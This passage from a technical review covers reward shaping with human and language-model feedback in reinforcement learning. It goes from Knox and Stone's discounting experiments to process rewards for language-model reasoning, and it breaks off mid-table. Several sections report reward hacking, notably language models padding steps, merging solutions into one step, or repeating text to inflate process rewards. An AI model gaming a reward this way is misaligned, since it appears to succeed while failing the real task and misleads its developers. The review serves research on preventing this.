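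They suggest starting B higher and decaying it more slowly in larger tasks, with new values found by hand each time. But a weight that lasts long enough to help in a large task can also keep an agent in a loop.

### Discounting heavily

A low γ makes loops less attractive because rewards from later laps count for little. Knox and Stone noticed that every earlier project that trained agents with human reward had used a low γ, apparently without anyone remarking on it. With hand-written rewards, γ is rarely below 0.9. Cobot used 0.7, the simulated robot cook and Halit Bener Suay and Sonia Chernova's work with robots used 0.75, and the voice-trained robot used 0.9. Some of these values were unpublished, and Knox and Stone learned them by writing to the researchers.

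Patrick Pilarski and colleagues also discounted reward steeply over time, although they used a γ of 0.99 when people trained the controller of a prosthetic limb. γ applies per step, and their steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of its full value. In the grid world of Knox and Stone, where a step takes about 800 milliseconds, the same discounting over time would require a γ of 0.2.

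TAMER sets the discount factor to zero, so rewards after the next step add nothing to the agent's return and the total praise on a loop no longer matters. The agent behaves optimally whenever the trainer gives the highest reward in each state to an optimal action. This condition is much weaker than requiring the reward to be potential-based. Correct ±1 labels meet it, as does praising correct actions without penalizing wrong ones.

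An agent with γ = 0 can still learn the wrong behavior from human feedback. Many participants in the dog experiment rewarded any step onto the path, including steps that led away from the house. For a dog with γ = 0, stepping back along the path is then as good as stepping forward, and it may wander. If a trainer consistently praises a wrong step more than the right one, an agent with γ = 0 will take the wrong step.

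Setting γ to 0 also makes learning easier. The Q-function then equals the reward function, so the learner only has to predict the trainer's next response, which is ordinary supervised learning.

The drawback of setting γ = 0 is that the trainer can communicate only a policy. With γ near 1, a trainer could reward the agent only for reaching the goal and leave it to work out the route. With γ = 0, the agent learns from that reward what to do in state 2 of the corridor, but not in states 0 and 1. Knox and Stone describe the trainer as forced to micromanage. If the usual route is blocked, an agent that has learned only which way to turn in each state has no reason to look for another. It also can't do better than the trainer's own idea of how to do the task.

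Heavy discounting is harder to use in shaping proper, where the learner adds human reward to a task reward and a single γ applies to the sum. At Cobot's 0.7, a task reward that arrives on the tenth step keeps about 4% of its value, so the agent would prefer a reward of 5 on the next step to a reward of 100 on the tenth. Lowering γ protects the agent from repeating a loop of actions to collect praise by changing which policy is optimal for the task.

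### Presenting the task as continuing

Knox and Stone looked for a way to keep γ high. They reasoned that when a trainer is generous, reaching the goal effectively punishes the agent, because the praise stops there. They considered two simple remedies. One is to make all rewards negative, which gives the agent an incentive to finish but works only if every ending is a good one. The other is to give the agent a positive reward forever after it reaches the end.

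The remedy they tested is closely related to the second. When the agent reaches the goal, the learner treats the move to the start state as an ordinary step and the task continues, so reaching the goal leads to more praise.

The change makes a constant positive bias in the trainer's rewards harmless. In a task that never ends, adding c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, so their order stays the same. The change also fixes the pacing in the corridor that one-sided praise caused. At γ = 0.99, an agent that always goes right receives praise of 1 on every step, for a discounted total of 100. An agent that paces between states 0 and 1 receives praise on every other step, for a total of 50.25. Always going right is better for any γ between 0 and 1.

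Knox and Stone repeated their live grid experiment in this form, with 107 trainers left after they removed unusable sessions. The agents at γ = 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 now succeeded at similar rates, whereas in the episodic version success had fallen as γ rose. The agents at 0.99 most often reached the goal all five times. Agents with generous trainers no longer did worse, and up to γ = 0.9, agents tended to do better the more positive their trainer's feedback was. Knox and Stone call the result at 0.99 the first successful case of an agent learning from live human reward while looking far ahead.

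They then tested what the successful agents had learned. They placed each one in ten cells off the best route, and 18 of the 19 agents trained at γ = 0.99 found the goal from all ten. In a harder test, they blocked the best route two cells below the goal:

| γ in training | Agents that still reached the goal |
|---|---|
| below 0.9 | none |
| 0.9 | 1 of 14 |
| 0.99 | 9 of 19 |
| 1 | 1 of 12 |

So some agents had learned where the goal was as well as how to get there, which γ = 0 rules out. The evidence is only suggestive, since more than half the agents at γ = 0.99 also failed. Knox and Stone add that, in the test from other cells, agents trained at different values of γ may have had different amounts of experience in those cells.

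### What happens when the learner updates only nearby states

In such a small grid, the agent could update its estimate for every cell many times per move, but no learner can do this in a large task. Knox and Stone therefore tried a planner that simulates 40-step paths from the agent's current position, so that nearby states get most of the updates. Q-learning is also biased toward nearby states, because it updates only the states it visits.

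At γ = 0.99 in the continuing task, agents with the local planner took a median of 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for agents that updated every cell. Far fewer of the local-planner agents reached it ten times (p = 0.0001).

The corridor shows the likely reason. Suppose a Q-learner starts with estimates of zero and a learning rate of 0.5, and the trainer praises steps to the right and ignores steps to the left. The agent walks from state 0 to state 2, and Q(0, right) and Q(1, right) both rise to 0.5. In state 2 both actions still have estimates of zero. If the agent happens to step left, Q(2, left) rises to 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.25. The step into the goal still has an estimate of zero, so the agent prefers to go left in state 2, and it moves back and forth between states 1 and 2 until a random action takes it to the goal.

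The optimal policy in this task is to go right, and the agent fails only because it hasn't discovered this. Praise makes familiar states look better than unfamiliar ones, and the trainer can't correct this by praising the final step because the agent never takes it. High initial value estimates would drive the agent to explore, but Knox and Stone expect that too much exploration would frustrate and confuse trainers, who would see the agent repeatedly acting against their feedback. They suggest mildly optimistic estimates as a possible compromise but don't test them.

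With the local planner, the continuing version had no detectable advantage over the episodic one in overall success, but it may have made agents less likely to relapse. Among agents that completed a perfect run early on, about 4 of 11 later went back to worse behaviour in the continuing version, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic version. This difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

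Knox and Stone also reran their mountain-car models, which use a locally biased learner, with the car returning to the start after each success. This continuing version performed significantly better at every γ from 0.3 up, with an advantage of 153 steps per episode at 0.99. But its performance still fell steadily as γ rose above 0.7 and was poor above 0.9.

In their last experiment they added a pit closer to the start than the goal was. A trainer who gives only punishment would now teach an episodic agent to jump into the pit, since that ends the punishment soonest. Agents that updated every cell again did much better in the continuing version. In the episodic version, the local planner beat the full one, presumably because it was worse at finding loops with net positive reward. Ho and colleagues also found that the more capable reward maximisers among their dogs often learned worse behaviour.

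Making a task continuing can also change which policy is optimal for the task reward. These experiments couldn't reveal this problem because they had no task reward. Suppose an agent can reach a reward of 5 in one step or a reward of 10 in three, and either one ends the episode. At γ = 0.99 the larger reward is worth 9.8, so the agent should take it. If the agent instead returns to the start each time, collecting 5 on every step is worth 500 and collecting 10 on every third step is worth about 330, so collecting 5 repeatedly becomes optimal even without human feedback. The episodic and continuing versions have the same optimal policy when there is a single goal and the aim is to reach it quickly.

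### Late praise and reversed mistakes

People take time to press a key, and by then the agent may be doing something else. This delay was mostly not a problem for Cobot, because its chosen actions were minutes apart and the program credited any feedback to the latest one. But Cobot also replied to people who spoke to it, and when some users rewarded or punished those replies, the program credited their feedback to the wrong action.

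TAMER spreads each signal over recent steps, according to how likely the trainer is to have meant each one. In the grid experiments, Knox and Stone assumed that a key press refers to something that happened between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds earlier, with every delay in that range equally likely. If a trainer presses the key 0.25 seconds after a new step begins, the window runs from 0.15 seconds before the step began to 0.1 seconds after, so the earlier step gets 60% of the credit and the new step gets 40%. A key press half a second into a step counts entirely toward that step.

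The designer has to choose the range of delays, and a range that suits one trainer may not suit another. A correction that assigns feedback only to past actions also cannot help with feedback that comes early, such as the rewards that people gave the robot cook for a bowl it had not yet picked up. More importantly for loops, the shares of each signal always add up to 1. Moving praise from one step to its neighbour changes which action the learner credits, but the undiscounted total over many laps stays the same, so a loop that earned net praise before the correction still earns it afterwards.

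According to Griffith and colleagues, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal (2008) added an "undo" response to punishment, in which the agent updates its estimate and then returns to the previous state. This gives the trainer a visible reaction, which may matter because people in the robot-cook study seemed to give up on punishment when the learner didn't respond to it at once.

Undo can also remove a loop that yields positive reward. In the corridor with a trapdoor, the agent received −1 for falling from state 2 to state 0 and then +1 for each of the two steps back, a net reward of 1 per lap. With undo, the agent receives −1 for the fall and immediately returns to state 2. It never takes the two rewarded steps, so the lap yields −1.

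This works only if the trainer punishes the mistake, so it doesn't help with trainers who only praise. The agent must also be able to reverse the action, which a robot cook can do after taking a spoon off the shelf but not after pouring batter into a tray.

### Which corrections carry a guarantee

| Correction | What it guarantees | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Small human reward | The agent's best policy is optimal for the task throughout training | Knowledge of what the cheapest mistake costs |
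| Fading the weight to zero | The task's optimum returns in the long run | A trainer who stops, and an agent that goes on exploring |
| γ = 0 | Loops have no extra value | In each state, the highest reward for an optimal action |
| Continuing task | Equal generosity on every step is harmless | γ below 1, a learner that can find the optimum, and a task whose optimum survives repetition |
| Drift, delay and undo | Nothing | A reasonable model of the trainer, or reversible actions |

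Only fading recovers the task's optimum from arbitrary feedback without any knowledge of the task, by eventually ignoring the feedback. To benefit from fading, the designer still needs to know how long the task takes to learn. Setting γ to 0 and making the task continuing both give assurances about the human reward, so they suit a designer who has no other reward to protect. Knox and Stone recommended a γ at or near 0 for practical use at the time, and a high γ in a continuing task for research, because they had found no learner that could look far ahead in a large task without getting stuck near the places where people had praised it.

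## Models that predict feedback where the human is silent

The corrections so far work on the signals the trainer gives. A designer can also fit a model to those signals and use it to predict feedback at every step, including steps the trainer never judged. TAMER does this when it predicts the next human reward. Adding such predictions to a task reward can again change which policy is optimal.

Suppose a trainer in the corridor has judged only the steps from states 0 and 1, praising steps to the right and scolding steps to the left. A learner that stores feedback in a table has no feedback for state 2. A model that takes position and direction as inputs can learn that "right is good" and apply it there too, which in effect raises the feedback likelihood L to 1. This fills gaps such as when the trainer has praised a step right but never scolded the step back.

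The model can spread a bias just as widely. If the trainer only praises, every label the model learns from is +1, so its best guess for every step is +1, including the leftward steps that the trainer passed over in silence. At γ = 0.99, pacing is worth 100 when the model fills the silence with praise, compared with 50.25 when the learner counted silence as zero. One mistaken label can also affect every step that the model treats as similar. Even a model that exactly reproduced a flawless trainer's labels would not give a potential-based reward in a task with discounting.

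### A feedback network with a confidence threshold

In *FRESH*, Xiao, Lu and colleagues (2020) added a model's predictions to the task reward in two Atari games, Bowling and Skiing. Both games give rewards late. In Skiing, the player learns only at the end how many gates it has passed.

The operator watches recordings of the agent's games, slowed down if necessary, and marks actions and states as good or bad. The operator can also answer "cannot tell" or skip the rest of a recording. Each mark is attached to a specific moment, which should remove most of the delay that affects live feedback.

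A neural network then learns from the marks to estimate, for each state, the probability that each action is the best. A "good" mark raises the probability of the marked action, and a "bad" mark raises the combined probability of the other actions. The network also estimates the probability that the state itself is good.

A neural network produces an answer for any input, however unfamiliar. Xiao and colleagues therefore gave it ten output branches for actions and ten for states, and trained each branch on a different random sample of the marks. The branches should agree where there are plenty of relevant marks and differ elsewhere. Confidence is 1 minus the standard deviation of their predictions, and the program ignores predictions below a confidence threshold. The agent receives

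R' = R + 0.2 × r_a + 0.1 × r_s

where r_a is 1 if the agent takes the predicted best action and r_s is 1 if it enters a state predicted to be good, provided that the prediction passes its threshold. Otherwise they are 0. The agent maximises R' by deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network. The operator adds marks every 30 episodes, and the feedback network retrains after every 300 new marks.

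The agent learned from 500 marks of human feedback in Bowling and 5,000 in Skiing. It averaged 187 in Bowling, 21.4% above a human expert, and matched the expert in Skiing. Deep Q-learning without feedback scored 70.5 in Bowling, but Deep TAMER, which uses a neural network and no task reward, scored about 180, so the task reward may have added little in that game. In Skiing, the agent did better than the feedback network choosing actions on its own, which suggests that the game's reward helped there.

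The shaping reward is still never negative, because a "bad" mark only changes which action the network ranks highest. About five of every six marks were "bad", perhaps because the operators were judging a lot of random play, whereas trainers in earlier experiments were more generous.

In the corridor, a perfect feedback network would therefore give a reward of 0.2 for each step right and nothing for each step left. Xiao and colleagues also clip the game's rewards, which would cut the corridor's goal reward from 10 to 1. At γ = 0.99, the return from state 2 would then be 1.2 for finishing and 9.95 for turning back and pacing forever.

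Xiao and colleagues noticed that their agent could fall into cycles early in training, so they added a penalty for nearly identical successive states. This penalizes an agent stuck in one place, but it could miss a loop through clearly different states. They point out that potential-based shaping would solve the cycling problem, but leave converting the network's output into a potential to future work.

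They report no test with deliberately wrong feedback. The closest evidence comes from varying the network in Bowling. With a single branch, the agent scored below the human expert on average and its results varied widely. Ten branches worked better than one, five or twenty. The best thresholds kept about 97% of the action predictions and 85% of the state predictions. A stricter action threshold or a looser state threshold gave worse results.

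These results show that filtering out unfamiliar states helps, but it does not remove mistakes an operator makes consistently. All ten branches learn such a mistake and agree on it, so the filter passes it with high confidence.

The action filter's formula is also flawed because it takes the standard deviation of the action *numbers*. If the branches split evenly between actions 2 and 3, the deviation is 0.53 and the prediction passes, but if they split evenly between actions 1 and 4, it is 1.58 and the prediction fails, although the branches disagree just as much in both cases.

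### Keeping the prediction out of the reward

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, wanted to handle feedback that arrives late, arrives rarely or stops altogether. Their agent trains two networks separately. One learns Q-values from the task reward alone. The other, H, predicts the trainer's immediate response, as in TAMER. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

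α_q × Q(s, a) + α_h × H(s, a)

Both weights start at 1. α_h is multiplied by 0.9999 on every step, so it halves about every 6,900 steps.

Human feedback never enters the Q-values, so praise can't accumulate round a loop, but the feedback can still mislead the agent for a while. In the corridor at γ = 0.99, stepping left from state 2 loses only 0.2 in task reward. If H wrongly rates that step one point above stepping right, the agent will keep turning back until α_h falls below 0.2, which takes about 16,000 steps. Random steps will still occasionally take the agent to the goal during that time, so it can keep learning the correct Q-values.

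Arakawa and colleagues tested this in a maze and a taxi game with simulated trainers, who gave +1 when the agent moved closer to its target and −1 otherwise. In the delayed condition, each signal arrived zero, one or two steps late, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The agent didn't know these probabilities and treated the three delays as equally likely.

- **Delay:** In the maze, adding the feedback directly to the task reward beat plain deep Q-learning when feedback was immediate. With delay, the two performed about the same.
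- **Rarity:** Less frequent feedback slowed every learner that used it, and Deep TAMER did particularly badly. The two-network agent was the most robust.
- **Stopping:** When feedback ended after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stagnated, while the two-network agent kept improving from the task reward.

In a demonstration, a small robot car learned to drive through a real maze while a camera read a person's face. A happy expression counted as +1, and expressions such as anger or sadness counted as −1. The car learned even though the classifier got the sign wrong about 15% of the time. If those errors were random, they would only have shrunk the average signal to 70% of its size.

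The simulated trainers are less convincing as substitutes for people. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a review, cautions that a distance formula may not reproduce real trainers' positive bias and shifting standards.

### When the task reward is the mistake

Both of those methods assume that the task reward is right. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, assume that the designer specified the reward wrongly and that the person's feedback should override it. Policy invariance would be a defect here because it would preserve the behaviour the person wants to remove.

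In the simplest test, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid gets +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step forward, but turning is free. It learns to turn on the spot and never step forward.

Their method pauses training every 10,000 or 20,000 steps to show the user the ten best episodes according to the current reward. The user marks any stretch of unwanted behaviour and explains the mark by naming a feature of the state, an action or a rule, such as "more than five orders in a week". The program turns each marked stretch into 10,000 variants by keeping what the explanation names and randomising the rest. A network learns from these variants to predict how often the user has marked similar behaviour, and the agent receives a penalty of λ times that prediction. Marking the same behaviour again increases the penalty, so the user doesn't have to specify its size, but the designer still has to choose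 λ.

| Task | Behaviour the user marked | Best λ tested | Average number of marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Four turns in a row | 0.1 | 3 |
| Highway driving | More than two lane changes in five steps | 2 | 123 |
| Stock ordering | More than five orders in a week | 0.5 | 4 |

At these settings, the agents eventually matched agents trained on the correct reward. In the highway task, the match was in the rate of lane changes. In the grid, training was slower with a λ of 0.2 than with 0.1. Gajcin and colleagues suggest that strong penalties also discourage good behaviour.

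All the users were programs that marked exactly the behaviour missing from the reward, and Gajcin and colleagues leave a study with real people to future work. If a real user gave the wrong explanation, a single mark would generate 10,000 misleading examples. The method also doesn't protect users from their own errors, because it is designed to let feedback change the best policy.

### Language models as the source of feedback

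A language model can take the trainer's place and answer as often as the designer likes. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, asked language models to compare consecutive states of a task and say whether the move was an improvement. From these rankings they fitted a score σ for every state. If a language model prefers s' to s in a fraction c of repeated queries, the best-fitting scores for that pair alone satisfy

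σ(s') − σ(s) = ln( c / (1 − c) )

This is 0 when c is 0.5, about 0.4 when c is 0.6 and about 2.2 when c is 0.9. An inconsistent language model therefore produces nearly equal scores.

Earlier methods used σ(s) as the reward, which lets the agent collect reward by staying in a high-scoring state. Lin and colleagues instead use the change, σ(s') − σ(s), so the reward is close to zero where the language model's output is uncertain.

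They call the score a potential, but the reward differs from potential-based shaping. It has no γ, the final state keeps its score, and the reward replaces the task reward instead of adding to it. If it were truly potential-based, the agent would learn nothing from it, because every policy would earn the same total, −Φ(s₀). The discounted sum of the changes over an episode of N steps is actually

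(1 − γ) × [σ(s₁) + γσ(s₂) + … + γᴺ⁻²σ(s_N₋₁)] + γᴺ⁻¹σ(s_N) − σ(s₀)

The weights on the later scores add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average of the scores the agent reaches, minus its starting score. Looping therefore can't earn the agent more than the gap between the highest score and its starting score. With scores of 0 to 3 in the corridor and γ = 0.9, the direct route earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.81 × 3 = 2.71. The agent does best by reaching high scores early and ending on the highest. If the language model ranks the goal highest, this is what the designer wants. Otherwise, the agent will head somewhere else.

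If γ = 1, the total reward is the final score minus the first, so the agent gains nothing by finishing sooner. Lin and colleagues found that both kinds of reward needed a penalty per step or a discount to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing the task. The reward based on the change in score was less sensitive to the size of the penalty.

Lin and colleagues tested three grid worlds with zero, one or two locked doors, and three simulated robots. In the grid worlds, GPT-4 ranked 98–100% of state pairs correctly, while the smallest model, Llama-3 8B, ranked 54–69% correctly. With one query per pair, agents using the two weaker models failed in both worlds with locked doors. The researchers then simulated rankings that were right only 60% of the time, with random errors. Ten queries per pair raised the agents' return from zero to nearly the optimum. If the errors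 are independent, the wrong answer gets a majority on about 17% of pairs with ten queries, while a single query is wrong on 40%.

Repeated queries can't correct an error that the language model makes every time. In the task with a hopping robot, the prompt asked the language models to compare speeds, and Lin and colleagues think the weaker models rewarded faster movement instead of steady movement forward. With those models, using the score itself as the reward worked better in this task than using the change in score.

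A language model can also write the shaping reward as a program. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* states that such programs are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, because nothing forces them to include the discount or take the potential-based form. In one grid task, where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, a generated program gave a reward of +0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and succeeded in about 5% of episodes. At the study's γ of 0.99, these bonuses can reach a discounted total of 2, while the goal reward is at most 1, and the agent receives the bonuses only while the episode lasts. A one-time bonus, such as for picking up the key, doesn't accumulate but can still change which route the agent prefers.

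In the same task, agents succeeded in 2.3% of episodes without shaping and in 58.3% with a reward program that a language model wrote in one attempt. The standard deviation was 47 points, so some programs worked and others hardly did. When the language model could revise its program after a short training run, guided by warnings about common failures, success rose to 97.6%. One warning appears when the shaped reward is high but success is low, for example when an agent is looping. This warning is sometimes a false alarm, and in a small test on another task, removing it increased success from 71% to 100%. When the language model had the same advice about failures for its first attempt, the gain from revision was not statistically significant in any of six comparisons.

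### Rewards for steps of reasoning

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning. When the reward comes from a model of people's preferences, that reward replaces the task reward. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the standard objective as the reward model's score minus a penalty for diverging from a reference version of the language model. Adding potential-based shaping would preserve the optimum of that objective, including the effects of any mistakes in the reward model.

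Step-level rewards for maths problems are closer to shaping in the strict sense, because a program can check the final answer, and that check is the task reward. It comes only at the end, so developers use process reward models to score every step of the reasoning. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), these models learn from labels that mark each step as correct, neutral or incorrect.

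The way step scores are combined determines what the language model can exploit. Suppose a solution has three correct steps and one wrong step. Its score is 3 if we count the correct steps and 0.75 if we average the step scores. If the language model adds sixteen trivial but correct steps, the count rises to 19 and the average to 0.95, though the answer is still wrong.

*ScalePRM* (2025) reports both this padding, which it calls step inflation, and the opposite. When training divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the language models put the whole solution into a single step and scored 1 out of 1. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) found that under ordinary step scores, reward climbed quickly while the text grew repetitive and accuracy fell. Its method, which ties each step's reward to the final outcome, resisted this.

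The same thing happens outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques that resemble human ones. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, so its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

Some fixes target a particular loop. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) subtracts 0.3 from the reward if a response goes in circles without reaching the right answer, much as Xiao and colleagues penalised an agent that got stuck. *Stop Summation* (2025) bases credit on the worst step instead of the sum. In the example above, padding would gain nothing because the wrong step would remain the worst.

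That study still had problems with other parts of its reward. One way of setting the baseline for step scores favoured responses with fewer steps, and the language model eventually wrote everything as one very long step. The process reward model also gave high scores to meaningless text, because it scored each step without information about whether anything would follow. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, concludes that every additional shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit.

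### Paying for the change in a score

A more general fix is to reward only progress. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) splits a response into segments and, after each one, scores the text so far against a reference solution. The reward for segment k is the change in score, m_k − m_k₋₁, with m₀ = 0, so a segment that leaves the score unchanged gets no reward.

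To see how close this is to potential-based shaping, let φ be the score and r the outcome reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Define the potential as Φ = φ − r. With γ = 1, the outcome reward plus the shaping reward for moving from s to s' is

r(s') + Φ(s') − Φ(s) = φ(s') − φ(s)

because r(s) is zero before the answer appears. So at every step before the end, paying for the change in score is the same as adding potential-based shaping to the outcome reward. If a complete solution scores 1, a successful response also ends with a potential of zero, as the theorem requires.

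A failed response does not. Its final potential is whatever score it reached, and true potential-based shaping would take all of that back at the end. Progressive point matching lets the language model keep it as partial credit:

| Scores after each segment | Result | Sum of scores | Sum of changes | Outcome reward plus true potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.6, 1 | correct | 1.9 | 1 | 1 |
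| 0.3, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 1 | correct, with padding | 3.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 | wrong | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

Partial credit can change which policy is best. Suppose one approach always scores 0.6 but never solves the problem, while another solves it half the time and otherwise scores 0. The outcome reward favours the second approach, with an average of 0.5 against 0, but partial credit favours the first, with 0.6 against 0.5. A designer may still accept this change, because a language model that almost never succeeds learns little from the outcome reward alone.

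Partial credit also weakens the protection against padding. An agent that paces in the corridor returns to the same states, so its gains and losses cancel. A language model's state is all the text so far, which only gets longer, so a repeated paragraph leads to a new state with its own score. If the scoring method scores repetition as progress, the language model is rewarded for repeating itself. Subtracting the score at the end would cancel that reward too.

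*SHAPE* (2026) also rewards gains in a potential, but its discount factor depends on the length of each segment, to discourage wasted text. If the return isn't discounted in the same way, each segment incurs an extra penalty of (1 − γ_k) times the potential it reaches, where γ_k is that segment's discount factor, and the potentials no longer cancel. *Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes using a model of output length as a potential, lists the usual conditions for the guarantee in language-model training, including a single discount factor and a potential that stays fixed while the policy learns.

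## Attempts to turn any feedback into a potential

The guarantee of Ng and colleagues covers shaping rewards built from potentials, but a trainer who presses a key supplies a reward, not a potential. Asking trainers for potentials would be awkward, because a potential rates a situation and trainers mostly judge what the agent has just done. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes an ideal method that would accept any reward function as advice, leave the optimal policy unchanged, and speed up learning when the advice is good. Researchers have been looking for such a method since at least 2003.

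### Potentials for actions

If a potential depends only on the state, two actions that lead to the same place must earn the same shaping reward, so it can't express advice such as "brake here". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave every pair of a state and an action its own potential. In look-ahead advice, the shaping reward is

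F(s, a, s', a') = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a)

where a' is the action the agent takes next. The potentials cancel along the path as before, except for the one the agent started from:

shaped Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

With state potentials, the subtraction was the same for every action in a state. Here it differs between actions, and it works against the advice. Suppose that in the corridor, with γ = 0.9, a step to the right has a potential of 2 and a step to the left has 0. In state 2 the shaped Q-values are 10 − 2 = 8 for right and 8.1 for left, so an agent that simply took the higher one would turn back. In state 1 they are 7 and 7.29, with the same result. The designer therefore has to undo the subtraction when the agent chooses, by having it take the action with the highest value of

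shaped Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a)

This sum equals the original Q-value, so the advice affects the agent's choices early on but not which action ranks highest in the long run. Wiewiora's result about starting estimates extends to actions, so the agent behaves as if it had started with Φ(s, a) in its table. An agent that starts with 2 for every step to the right heads for the goal at once, and experience later overwrites the 2.

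The other form, look-back advice, compares the current action with the previous one:

F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(s_prev, a_prev) / γ

From any moment on, these rewards add up to −Φ(s_prev, a_prev) / γ. The agent has already taken the previous action when it chooses the next one, so the total is the same for every choice and the agent needs no correction. No later action cancels the potential of an episode's last action, so the program has to cancel it at the end. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) reports that Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan worked out the theory only for look-ahead advice.

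Harutyunyan and colleagues also show why potentials are an unnatural way to give advice. An expert who wants to encourage one action in one state might set the potential of that state-action pair to 1 and leave all the others at 0. With no discounting, the look-ahead reward for taking that action is 0 − 1 = −1, which punishes the agent for doing what the expert wanted. To give a reward of +1, the expert would also have to raise the potentials of whatever the agent can do next, which requires knowing where the action leads.

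### Potentials that change during learning

A trainer's comments also arrive while the agent is learning, so any potential built from them has to change as it goes. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if the shaping reward carries two time indices:

F(s, t, s', t') = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time at which the agent arrived in s, and t' is the time at which it arrived in s'. The discounted rewards along a path are then

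[γΦ(s₁, t₁) − Φ(s₀, t₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂, t₂) − Φ(s₁, t₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀, t₀)

Each potential still cancels, because the program subtracts the same number when the agent leaves a state as it added when the agent arrived. Suppose that, in the undiscounted corridor, state 1 has potential −2 when the agent enters it, and a comment raises the potential to −1 while the agent is there. The step to state 2, whose potential is −1, should earn −1 − (−2) = 1. If the program used the new potential for state 1, the step would earn 0 and the total for the route would be 2 when it should be 3. Errors of this kind could also add reward, so that the agent gains by going around a loop.

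Before this proof, some researchers believed that the agent could not converge until the potential had. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with potentials that never converged. Their agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps, with a reward of −1 per step and 100 at the goal. Each time it entered a state, the program drew a new random potential for that state, either between 0 and 50 or between 0 and the distance to the goal. The second range encourages the agent to move away from the goal. In 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, the shaped agents learned more slowly than an unshaped one but still found the 41-step route.

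They also tried a game in which two agents earn 10 if they coordinate and −10 if they fail to, and can avoid the risk by settling for 5. Unshaped agents learned to coordinate less than 10% of the time. Agents with random potentials learned it more often, and they never settled on the losing outcome, even when the potentials favoured it. The random rewards changed what the agents explored, which helped here more by luck than by guidance.

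A potential that changes during training is no longer equivalent to a set of starting estimates, since the designer can't build later changes into those estimates in advance. It can keep steering exploration throughout training, which makes it a plausible way to use human feedback if someone can turn that feedback into Φ.

### Learning a potential from the advice

Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed an automatic way to do this. Let A(s, a) be the advice, meaning the reward that the person wants the agent to receive for taking action a in state s. The shaping reward should equal the advice:

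γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a)

Rearranging gives

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s', a')

This has the form of a Bellman equation. It describes the Q-values of a task whose reward is the *negated* advice. The agent already knows how to learn Q-values, so it can learn Φ as a second table alongside its first, from the same experience:

Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β [ −A(s, a) + γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) ]

where β is a learning rate. Each time Φ changes, the agent uses the old and new values in the formula with two time indices. Once Φ has settled, it equals minus the total discounted advice that the agent can expect from that point on. On any one step, the shaping reward is then

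F = A(s, a) + γ ( Φ(s', a') − E[Φ(s', a')] )

The bracket measures how much the next state and action differ from the average ones. Its average is zero, so the expected shaping reward is exactly the advice. For this to work while the agent's behaviour is still changing, the agent has to learn Φ faster than Q.

In the corridor with a trainer who only praises, let γ = 0.99. An agent that paces between states 0 and 1 can expect discounted praise totaling 50.25 from state 0, so Φ(0, right) settles at −50.25 and Φ(1, left) at −49.75. The shaping reward is then 0.99 × (−49.75) + 50.25 = 1 for the step right and 0.99 × (−50.25) + 49.75 = 0 for the step left. These are the trainer's rewards, written as differences of potentials.

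Harutyunyan and colleagues concluded that the method was policy-invariant. In their derivation, the optimal shaped Q-value equals the original optimal Q-value minus Φ₀, the table's initial potential. If the table starts at zero, the agent needs no correction when it chooses actions.

Their first experiment was a simplified version of the bicycle problem. An agent on a 20 × 20 grid had to get from the top left corner to the bottom right, and the advice gave +1 for every step right or down. When the researchers added the advice directly to the task reward, the agent got worse over time as it discovered a loop. When they passed the same advice through a learned potential, the agent learned much faster than one with no advice.

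In their second experiment, an agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 10,000 steps, with an advice reward of 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole leaned. At the end of training, the learned potential averaged 9,982 steps, compared with 5,115 for an unadvised agent and 9,511 for one that received the advice directly. Loops do little harm in this task because the aim is to keep going. Each variant used its best discount factor, which was only 0.4 for the learned potential. With every variant at 0.8, the learned potential still led, averaging 8,662 steps against 6,357 for direct advice.

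### Forty-five key presses for Mario

The advice in both experiments came from a formula. *Shaping Mario with Human Advice* (Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, 2015), a demonstration from the same year, used advice from people. Volunteers watched an agent play a version of Super Mario Bros. at 25 decisions per second and pressed a key whenever they thought it had done something good. They could not express disapproval. They advised the agent for its first 5 episodes, and it then learned alone for another 95.

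Each average covers 21 runs, and the figures after ± are standard errors:

| Advisers | Points during the advice phase | Points over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
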